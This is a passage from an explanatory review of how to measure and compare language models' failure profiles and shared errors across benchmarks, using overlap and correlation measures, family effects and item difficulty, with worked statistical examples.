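Qwen3.5-122B and Gemini 3 Pro gave an exact answer equally often, but the distance between their failure profiles is about 0.46. Qwen usually used all its commands searching and submitted nothing, while Gemini usually submitted files, and most often they were all wrong. A developer might give Qwen more commands or tell it to answer before they run out, but neither change would do much to correct Gemini's wrong answers.

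The program's rules always give the same label to the same attempt, so these differences don't depend on a labeller's judgment. But the labels describe only how an attempt ended, so a model that misunderstood the weakness and one that looked in the wrong folder both appear under "no correct file". Running out of commands, the most common failure across all 27 models, also depends directly on a limit the researchers chose.

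Accuracy is a poor guide to a model's failure profile even when scores are far apart. *COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten search agents, which are models that query the web and read pages over many steps. Its 200 questions require evidence from at least two languages. One requires the agent to identify a town through a church that the underlying database names only in French and a person it names only in Serbian. Because the researchers recorded the languages and linking facts for each question, a program could find the earliest stage at which a search went wrong. Some agents never searched in all the necessary languages. Others did but missed a linking fact, and a few came across the answer but still got the question wrong.

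Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate agent, at 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the least, at 33.8%. Both failed mainly at the language stage, which accounted for 80.7% of Opus's classifiable errors and about three-quarters of those for each of the two DeepSeek models. Kimi-K3 more often reached the right languages and then lost the trail, which accounted for 54.7% of its errors. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between, at about 40%.

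The program recorded only the first failure in each search, so the figures don't show how well Opus would have followed the chain of evidence in searches that failed before that step. Any "first error" rule has this limitation.

### When the differences are smaller than they look

A paper may describe several models as having distinct profiles when only one of them stands out. In *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each translated 100 English descriptions of systems into TLA+, a language for stating precisely how software may behave. Each model wrote one specification per description. A parser checks the grammar of each specification. A second program then explores every state the system can reach and tests whether the required properties hold. This program uses a configuration file, written in advance, that refers to parts of the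 specification by name.

| Outcome | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Names do not match the configuration | 71 | 42 | 61 |
| Does not parse | 11 | 37 | 13 |
| Malformed formula about time | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Other failure | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Bisharat and colleagues conclude that the three models have distinct failure profiles. Based on the counts, Gemini's profile is 0.33 from GPT-5's and 0.29 from Opus's, mainly because so many of Gemini's specifications did not parse. GPT-5 and Opus are only 0.10 apart, and two samples of about 90 failures from a single profile would typically differ by about 0.08 by chance. GPT-5 wrote 12 malformed formulas and Opus wrote 3, which may be a real difference, but each model produced only one output per description, so there is no second run to test it against. The set-up might also explain Gemini's difference,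 because Gemini ran at a temperature of zero while the other two models used their providers' default settings.

At least two of the three models had the same outcome on 85 of the 100 descriptions, and Bisharat and colleagues infer that the failures depend on the specification as much as on the model. However, one type of failure is so common that models will often share it by coincidence. If the three models' outcomes were unrelated, at least two would still match on about 76 descriptions. All three models had a naming failure on 29 descriptions, compared with about 18 if outcomes were unrelated. This is stronger evidence than the 85 matches that some descriptions tend to cause a particular mistake.

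Those naming failures result partly from the test itself. In one of them, a model described a 12-hour clock in valid TLA+ but called the main formula "Spec" where the configuration expected "HC". The description did not list such names, so the model had to work them out. When Bisharat and colleagues supplied them in the prompt, the share of correct specifications rose from 10.0% to 18.7% across the three models. Listing the names in the prompt would therefore reduce the most common failure type in all three profiles.

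### Resemblance within a model family

If related models fail in similar ways, someone could estimate a large model's failure profile from smaller, cheaper models in the same family. *CritICL* tested this as part of a method for improving large models by adding critiques of small models' mistakes to the large model's prompt. Models from the Qwen and Llama families answered questions from MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. GPT-4o mini then gave each wrong answer up to five labels from a list of failure types.

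*CritICL* compares the resulting profiles in several ways. The rank correlation measures how similarly two models' failure types are ordered by frequency, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The next column gives the number of failure types that are among the ten most frequent for both models.

| Large model | Compared with | Rank correlation | Shared among top ten | Jensen-Shannon distance |
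|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.79 | 7 | 0.083 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.82 | 8 | 0.071 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 8 | 0.068 |
| | Three small Qwen models combined | 0.91 | 9 | 0.041 |
| | Three small Llama models combined | 0.46 | 4 | 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.74 | 7 | 0.091 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.78 | 7 | 0.079 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 8 | 0.073 |
| | Three small Llama models combined | 0.88 | 9 | 0.047 |
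| | Three small Qwen models combined | 0.43 | 4 | 0.146 |

On every measure, models from the same family have more similar failure profiles than models from different families, and within each family the similarity increases with the size of the small model. Similarity across families is weak. The method's standard list has 20 failure types, so two random top-ten lists would share five types on average, but the Qwen and Llama models share only four. Still, the positive rank correlations suggest that some types are common or rare in both families.

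In both families, the three small models combined matched the large one better than any of them did alone. *CritICL* attributes this to different small models revealing different parts of the family's range of failures. Another possible explanation is that the small models' individual peculiarities partly cancel out in the average. Combining models is not enough by itself, because the combined profile of small models from a different family matched the large model worse than any single small model from its own family did.

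Consistent with this, critiques of mistakes by a model's own family raised its score more than critiques of the other family's mistakes did. Over three sets of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 68.8% with five ordinary worked examples in its prompt, 70.3% with critiques of mistakes by small Llama models, and 71.6% with critiques of mistakes by small Qwen models. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 63.3% with ordinary examples, 64.9% with critiques of Qwen mistakes, and 66.2% with critiques of Llama mistakes. This result does not depend on how the distance between profiles is measured, although the same machine-made labels determined which critiques went into the prompt.

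*CritICL* suggests that models in the same family have similar failure profiles because they share an architecture, training data and methods of instruction, but it did not test this hypothesis. The evidence comes from two families, and the table gives no uncertainty intervals and does not compare two runs of the same model.

Models from the same family can also have different failure profiles when they differ in ability. Priyanshu and colleagues included three Antares models, small models trained specifically to find vulnerable files. The largest, Antares-3B, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, and the distance between their profiles is 0.16. Antares-3B is farther from Antares-350M, at 0.28, mainly because the smaller model tended to submit far too many files. Ability probably affects the profiles because several of the study's failure types, such as finding some but not all of the correct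 files, indicate partial success. Models of similar ability will then have similar profiles whatever their origin. *CritICL*, by contrast, lists kinds of reasoning mistake, such as a skipped step or a wrong formula, which a weak and a strong model can make in the same proportions.

### Whether a profile is a fixed trait of a model

*Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) comes close to treating the error profile as a fixed trait of a model, calling it "a property of each model, not of the input". If it were fixed, researchers could measure it once and rely on it afterwards. The paper's evidence is a comparison of English-to-Ukrainian translations in which an automated method marked the errors.

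| Model | Accuracy errors | Terminology errors | Fluency and style errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.6% | 48.2% | 14.2% |

The total variation distance is 0.16. Xu and colleagues give percentages but not the number of errors behind them. A difference of this size would need about 110 independent errors from each model to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, and errors in the same passage are seldom independent.

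If the difference is real, the models must have contributed to it, since both translated the same texts. But the claim also requires that the profiles stay the same when the texts change, and a comparison on one set of texts cannot show that. The way these texts were selected gives reason to doubt it. An automated search chose them because translation systems did badly on them, and the five hardest topics it found were all legal, such as leasehold estates and the difference between a prison and a jail. Such texts are full of technical terms, so a high share of almost any model's errors would probably be in terminology. Xu and colleagues note that a search guided by a measure of fluency would turn up more fluency errors.

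A proper test measures how much one model varies across several conditions, and checks whether that variation is smaller than the differences between models. Verma's counts allow a small version of this test.

| Profiles compared | What differs | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The model | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini | The model | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | The model | 0.53 |
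| Claude Sonnet 4.6, strict and loose length limits | The limits | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general and financial questions | The task | 0.59 |

A new length limit or a new set of questions changed a model's profile about as much as replacing the model did. Looser limits shifted Sonnet 4.6's profile by a distance of 0.64, both when it wrote new answers under them and when its old answers were rechecked against them, so the change does not depend on the model writing anything different. The overlong summaries exceeded the original limits by 9% on average and the overlong answers by 15%, so a few dozen extra characters would have removed many of the failures.

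Verma concludes that the profile depends on the model, the constraints, the prompt and the task together. The table supports this, although it covers only four models and one kind of work. Formatting failures may also be unusually sensitive to the rules, since the rules define what counts as a failure, and reasoning mistakes could well be more stable. The experiments with critiques in *CritICL* suggest some carry-over between subjects. On graduate-level science questions, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 74.4% with critiques of science mistakes, 72.6% with critiques of mathematics mistakes and 68.6% with five ordinary examples.

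Changes to the prompt are harder to interpret, because a change in the labels can look like a change in behavior. Verma gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an extra pair of examples, one correct and one with the forbidden code marks. The share of attempts that failed because of code marks fell from 49.0% without the examples to 25.0% with them, while the share labelled as too long rose from 14.4% to 22.7%, as if the model had exchanged one fault for another.

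It probably had not. The labelling program gave any answer with code marks that label alone, whatever else was wrong with it. When Verma removed the marks and checked what was inside, more than half of Haiku's marked answers contained a second fault, nearly always a text over the limit. Counting these hidden cases, overlong texts occurred in 37.8% of attempts without the examples and 36.9% with them. The new prompt had mostly exposed a fault that was there all along. (The two groups of attempts were not matched by question, so the figures say little about how well the new prompt works.)

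The same check distinguishes Haiku from Sonnet 5. Code marks were the most common failure for both, but only 4 of Sonnet 5's 41 marked answers had a second fault, compared with 350 of Haiku's 640. A program that strips the marks would fix nine in ten of Sonnet 5's marked answers and fewer than half of Haiku's.

Zeng and colleagues encountered a similar complication when they varied the prompt language. They asked each question in English, Chinese and a third language chosen to suit one of its clues. The table combines the errors of all ten agents and omits the less common types.

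| Where the search failed | Chinese prompt | English prompt | Chosen language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached some of the needed languages | 51.3% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Switched to the wrong language | 16.7% | 14.4% | 34.3% |
| Reached the languages, missed evidence | 22.0% | 29.1% | 43.6% |

The definitions partly explain why the chosen language seems to help agents get further while sending more of them in the wrong direction. For example, if a question needs French and Serbian, an agent with an English prompt that searches in French but not in Serbian has reached some of the needed languages. An agent with a French prompt that also misses Serbian gets no credit for French, because it started there, and if it tries Italian, the program records a switch to the wrong language. Yet the two agents may have searched in exactly the same languages. The larger share of searches that reached all the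 languages has a similar cause, because the second agent had only one language left to find.

Some habits persist when the conditions barely change. After testing the models on the vulnerable projects, Priyanshu and colleagues gave them the repaired versions, where the correct response was to submit no files. Models that had often submitted nothing for the vulnerable projects did so again at almost the same rate.

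| Model | Submitted nothing, vulnerable project | Submitted nothing, repaired project |
|---|---|---|
| Antares-3B | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.4% | 58.2% |
| CodeScout-14B | 58.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% | 74.5% |

The order of the models hardly changes, as we would expect of a stable trait. The trait is rather discouraging, because the rates should have risen sharply once the weakness was gone, and only GLM-5.2's came close to doing so. For the other models, the presence of the weakness seems to have little effect on whether they submit files. This is also an easy test of a profile's stability, because the repaired projects are nearly identical to the vulnerable ones, and the instructions and command budget were the same.

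A new version of a model can have a different failure profile from its predecessor. In 29 of GPT-4o's 40 failures in Verma's study, the model returned the format description, which none of the three GPT-5.6 models did. New versions can also introduce failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never put code marks around an answer in 502 attempts, but its successor, Sonnet 5, failed for that reason in 35 of 199 attempts at the same general-knowledge questions. This may be partly because Sonnet 4.6 ran at a temperature of zero, a setting that Sonnet 5 does not accept. Whatever the cause, users who upgraded could not have predicted Sonnet 5's most common failure from Sonnet 4.6's profile.

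## Measuring whether models fail on the same items

Finding out whether two models fail on the same items requires comparing their results item by item, because failure profiles do not show this. Suppose models C and D answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each model fails 20, including 10 that both fail.

| | D right | D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C right | 70 | 10 |
| C wrong | 10 | 10 |

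Their error overlap, which many papers call the Jaccard overlap, is the number of items both models fail divided by the number that at least one fails. Here it is 10/30, or 0.33, compared with the 0.11 expected by chance at these failure rates.

This chance level rises with the failure rate. If two models fail independently, each on a share $p$ of the items, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.03 when they fail 5% of the items, 0.33 when they fail half and 0.67 when they fail 80%. An overlap of 0.33 is therefore a sign of strongly related failures if both models fail 5% of the items, but is no more than chance if both fail half. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* gives the chance level for one of its datasets, about 0.13.

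### The joint-failure formula

A correlation separates the effect of the failure rates from the tendency to fail together. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first model fails an item and 0 when it succeeds, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second. The averages of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both models fail, so its average is the joint failure rate. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

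$$\text{Cov}(E_1,E_2) = P(\text{both fail}) - p_1p_2.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with frequency $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the rate at which both models would fail the same item if their failures were independent, and the second is the excess over that rate. For C and D, $0.10 = 0.04 + 0.16\rho$, so the correlation is 0.375. The next table applies the formula to other pairs of models that each fail 20% of the items.

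| Correlation | Joint failure | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.11 |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 0.26 |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.00 |

The failure rates also limit how far two models can differ. Their joint failure rate cannot exceed the lower of the two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, or fall below $p_1+p_2-1$ when that number is positive. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models that fail 10% and 5% of the time. Their joint failure rate would be 0.5% if their failures were independent and 5% if the better model failed only where the worse one did.

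In that second case the overlap would be only 0.5, even though the weaker model fails on every item that the better model does. *EpiLens* (2026), a test of how well models label epidemiology papers, contains a real example. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake about geography on 12 of 122 papers in at least one of five runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 23. Flash also failed on 11 of Pro's 12 papers, yet the overlap is 0.46, and with these failure rates it could not have exceeded 0.52. Failure rates also limit the correlation, so Gorbett and colleagues divide it by the highest value that the rates allow. For the two Gemini models, the correlation is 0.61 out of a possible 0.69, or 90%.

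### Measures that also compare the answers

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, is Cohen's kappa applied to right and wrong results. C and D have the same result on 80 of 100 questions, 70 right and 10 wrong. They would be expected to have the same result on 68 by chance, so their error consistency is (80 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.375. Error consistency equals the correlation whenever two models have the same failure rate.

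Neither measure depends on *which* wrong answer a model gave. If C and D chose the same wrong option on 6 of their 10 shared failures, their agreement when both are wrong is 60%. This figure doesn't reflect how often they fail together, so it would also be 60% if they shared 5 failures and chose the same wrong option on 3.

Goel and colleagues combine both kinds of information. Their similarity measure, as Kim and colleagues describe it, adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For example, a simplified version could use only the chosen options. C and D chose the same option on 76 questions. By chance, they would both be right on 64 and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3, one-third of the 4 they would both fail. The adjusted similarity is (76 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or 0.31. It would be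 0.42 if C and D had chosen the same wrong option on all ten shared failures, and 0.13 if they had done so on none. Error consistency would be 0.375 in all three cases.

| Measure | C and D | Adjusts for failure rates | Separates different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.33 | No | No |
| Correlation of failures | 0.375 | Yes, apart from the ceiling | No |
| Error consistency | 0.375 | Yes | No |
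| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | Uses only shared failures | Yes |
| Simplified form of Goel's similarity | 0.31 | Yes | Yes |

### The case that models fail alike

Kim and colleagues carried out the largest comparison of wrong answers. They used the responses of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. The 60% agreement mentioned earlier comes from HELM, where random guessing would give a third. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, two models that both failed a question gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than they would by guessing randomly.

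Models that fail the same question can be expected to agree more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If a question's three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the models that fail it, two such models would agree 54% of the time even if they had nothing else in common, compared with 33% if they picked a wrong option at random. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the questions, although shared wrong answers affect a vote count just as much whatever their cause.

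Related models agreed more often, and so did accurate ones. The next table gives the estimated increase in agreement, in percentage points, with the other measured characteristics held constant.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

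On HELM, then, accuracy mattered far more than sharing a developer. Good models may be converging, or they may fail mostly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as agreeing on an error. Kim and colleagues' figures do not separate these explanations.

Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

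This agreement distorts grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and marked the others against its answers, a wrong answer counted as correct if it matched the judge's mistake. Models less accurate than the judge therefore scored too high, especially if they came from the same company as the judge. More accurate models scored too low because they lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong.

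*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions written by law students and lawyers. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If this is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, it is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because that share is at least half when two models fail.) A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

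The majority vote was right about 84% of the time, compared with about 75% for the average model, and it beat 11 of the 15 models. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. But if the models' failures had been unrelated, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared failures lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 points.

The errors of the strongest current models can overlap just as much. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate, and of the 43 passages that at least one of them misclassified, both misclassified 27. That is an overlap of 0.63, almost the same as the 0.64 between the two best Qwen models. If their errors were unrelated, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would be expected to share between two and three.

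The correlation between models' forecasting errors is misleading, although it appears to be even stronger evidence that models fail on the same items. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that had since been settled. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

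However, each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even unrelated forecasts can have highly correlated errors. Suppose that 40% of the questions end in "yes" and two forecasters guess probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome contributes 0.24 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the guesses contribute 0.04. The correlation of their errors is 0.24/0.28, or 0.86, which is higher than Spiro's figure. Better evidence of a common fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

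### What changing the model family achieves

People who want independent errors often choose models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 open-weight models from five families, using true and false statements from five datasets. They counted a shared error when two models accepted the same false statement. They recorded each model's own answers and also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. They used two kinds of probe to compare families.

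| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False statements both accepted, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation of errors, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False statements both accepted, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes but hardly changed the number of shared errors. Part of this follows from the formula. For two models that each fail 20% of the time, a drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers joint failure only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because the models would both fail on 4% of items even if their failures were independent. The actual drop was even smaller because two families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs.

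Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the three families that had several models. With the first probe, the part of joint failure due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, and total joint failure still fell by only about one point. With the second probe, the total did not change. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so which models are paired matters much more than whether they come from the same family.

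Accuracy had a larger effect. When Gorbett and colleagues set the models' own answers to accept as many statements as the first probe did, two models accepted the same false statement 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for their probes. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer overall, since their errors were at least as correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the models' answers). The family comparison covers only probes, so it is indirect evidence about the text that models write.

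Measuring shared errors normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish a minimum without one. They pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". One statement in each pair must be false, so two models that each accept the whole pair have made the same error. If two models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one, the method finds 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that two models jointly accepted were false, and the method could confirm only 2% to 11%.

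### The case that models fail apart

The best-known numbers on the other side are less different than they seem. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, a verifier receives a research report or a record of an AI agent's programming work and decides whether it meets one written requirement. The low error overlap mentioned earlier between Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 16.1% on 1,615 report requirements and 20.6% on 843 programming requirements. The paper presents this as a sign that errors depend more on the verifier than on the difficulty of the requirement.

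These verifiers rarely fail, so their errors would overlap very little by chance. Their balanced accuracy, which weights met and unmet requirements equally, suggests failure rates of about 5% to 9% on reports and 11% to 15% on programming. If the published figures are Jaccard overlaps, chance would produce roughly 4% on reports and 7% on programming. If they are shared errors as a fraction of the smaller error set, chance would produce about 8.5% and 14.5%. On either reading, the verifiers fail together more often than chance predicts, though most of their errors are not shared.

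The models fail on different items partly because they differ in strictness. On programming, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. Strict verifiers mostly err by rejecting work that meets a requirement and permissive ones by accepting work that doesn't, so these errors can't fall on the same items. The models' relative strictness also changed with the task, and Claude was the strict one on reports.

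*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, a version of Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, had nearly the same score, with 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 questions only one of them was right. If their failures had been unrelated, there would have been about 2,834 such questions.

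The next table puts these comparisons on a common scale. It uses the verifier failure rates estimated above and treats the verifiers' overlaps as Jaccard overlaps.

| Models and task | Failure rates | Overlap | Chance overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three verifiers, research reports | 5–9% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Three verifiers, programming | 11–15% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Phi and DeepSeek, reasoning | 44% and 44% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
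| Two Gemini models, geography labels | 10% and 19% | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, financial passages | 7% and 7% | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The verifiers, like Phi and DeepSeek, have a correlation of 0.22 to 0.24. Gorbett and colleagues found 0.26 between families and treated it as a warning about shared errors. So much of the apparent conflict in the literature comes from describing similar, moderate correlations in different ways. The high correlation on financial passages is a real exception, and *FinGREAT* leaves open whether it comes from the models or from ambiguous passages.

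Two models can fail on different items without having different skills. In one of the tasks that Luo and colleagues examined, BgGPT was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "no". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. The two models never failed on the same question, but each would have got the same results by always giving one answer, so their results are not evidence that either can do the task.

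Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gains or loses from such leanings toward particular answers. Removing the estimated effect moved Phi from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. In a separate analysis of 100 models, allowing for further differences between models improved predictions of held-out results, so these leanings do not explain all the differences between models.

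Chance variation between runs also makes models look more different than they are. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the faults that models found when they reviewed the same material. Two sessions with one model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while sessions with different models shared 37% to 46%. Changing the model reduced the overlap, but assuming that one model would repeat its findings exactly would overstate the effect. The same caution applies to *KWBench* (2026), a test of open-ended office work, in which Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47. The sets of passed tasks overlapped by 31.7%, so Opus passed about 26 of the 47 tasks that GPT-5.4 passed. If Opus had passed all 47, the overlap would have been 77%.

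### How far difficulty explains shared failures

Two models can fail on the same items just because some items are harder than others. For example, suppose a test has 20 hard questions and 80 easy ones, and every model has a 60% chance of failing each hard question and a 10% chance of failing each easy one. If two models fail independently on each question, each fails about 20 questions, 12 hard and 8 easy. Both fail about 8 of the same questions, 7.2 hard and 0.8 easy. If all questions were equally hard and each model still failed 20, they would share only about 4 failures. The correlation between the two models' failures is 0.25, close to what Gorbett and colleagues found between families.

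More generally, let $q$ be the probability that a model fails a given item. For unrelated models, the joint failure rate is the average of $q^2$, which exceeds $p^2$ by the variance of $q$. Unrelated models therefore fail together more often when items differ more in difficulty, so a correlation of 0.25 is not by itself evidence that two models share training data or a way of reasoning. A correlation as high as 0.75 requires items that nearly every model of that quality fails, or some closer connection between the models.

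Difficulty also helps to explain why overlap changes so much between tasks. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared the questions that three Llama models still got wrong after receiving feedback. On AIME, a mathematics competition, all three models missed 5 of the 14 questions that at least one missed. On five-digit multiplication, the share was only 0.7%. A plausible reason is that a few competition problems are much harder than the rest, while five-digit multiplications are all about equally hard and a model can slip on any of them. *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) also found that overlap varied substantially between tasks and between pairs of models.

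Only 5 of the 305 Colombian law items were missed by all 15 models, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect differences between particular models. But an item that some models pass and others fail may be too hard for the weaker ones. The published scores allow a comparison with two extremes, one in which the models' failures are unrelated and one in which each model solves every item that a weaker model solves.

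| | Unrelated failures | Observed | Perfect ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items all 15 models got right | 3 | 95 | 176 |
| Items all 15 models got wrong | 0 | 5 | 29 |

Many items are easy or hard for nearly all models, but the best model fails 24 items that at least one weaker model solves. Some shared failures have little to do with legal skill. Two of the ten hardest items refer to a document that the models did not receive, another concerns a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data, and one has an answer option that reads "thirty percent (10%)".

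Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the groups reflected ability more than developer. This is weak evidence about shared mistakes, because strong models often choose the same option when they are both right. For this reason, most of the measures above adjust for accuracy or look only at failures.

### Failures that difficulty does not explain

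If failures depended only on an item's difficulty and a model's ability, any given item would be equally hard for two groups of models with the same ability. Researchers who design school examinations test for exceptions, which they call *differential item functioning*. For instance, a question about sailing may be easier for children from the coast than for equally able children from inland.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, applied this idea to five model families on five benchmarks. They modeled the log-odds that model $m$ from family $f$ answers item $i$ correctly as

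$$\eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{i,f}.$$

Here $\eta_{im}$ represents the model's abilities, which can be many, and how much the item depends on each. The term $b_i$ is the item's easiness, and $\delta_{i,f}$ is any remaining advantage or disadvantage for the family on that item. To see whether these remaining effects were more than noise, Zheng and Yang split the people and organizations that published the models into two halves and estimated the effects separately in each.

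The family differences partly repeated across the two halves. Of the 20% of items with the largest differences in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top 20% in the other half, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Among those items, the same family had the advantage in both halves in 44% to 73% of cases. The differences correlated moderately across the halves, between 0.31 and 0.59.

These family effects can change which of two closely scored models ranks higher. Zheng and Yang rescored the models on the half of the items with the smallest family differences, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. The overall rankings hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, however, 47% of pairs from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped ranks, compared with 18.5% when the items were chosen at random. Three other benchmarks showed a similar excess and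 one showed none. Pairs from the same family also swapped more often than expected, but the excess was smaller, so family differences explain only part of the effect. No family gained on every benchmark, and Zheng and Yang looked for types of content that might explain the differences but found nothing reliable.

Failures confined to one model family seem to be rare. *RankLLM* (2026) weighted the failures of 30 models on 35,550 questions by the models' strength, and looked for questions on which a single family accounted for more than 90% of the weighted total. It found 246 (0.69%), and the family was Qwen in 232 of them. This result is compatible with Zheng and Yang's, because such a strict threshold can miss questions on which one family is unusually weak but several models from other families also fail.

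Another way to look for such patterns is to predict one model's failures from those of other models. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) took 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models had failed. The method groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. Saban left out one of 18 models at a time, built the groups from the rest, and predicted the groups in which the omitted model would fail more than half of the tasks.

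| Prediction based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| What most other models do | 0.74 |
| The five most similar models | 0.84 |
| The most similar model | 0.88 |

The AUC is the probability that the method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen group that the model fails than to one it passes, so guessing would score 0.5. Most of the gain over guessing comes from knowing what models generally fail on. Knowing which model the new one resembles adds 0.14 to the AUC. These results support both sides of the debate, since some tasks are hard for most models and similar models also share particular weaknesses.

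More than half of the results for twelve of the models were missing, and Saban filled them with averages. Predictions with five similar models ranged from near-perfect for GPT-4o mini to no better than guessing for Yi-34B. Saban also classes 836 of the tasks as universal failures, which is surprisingly many for benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU. Faulty scoring could account for some of them.

### Failing together in different ways

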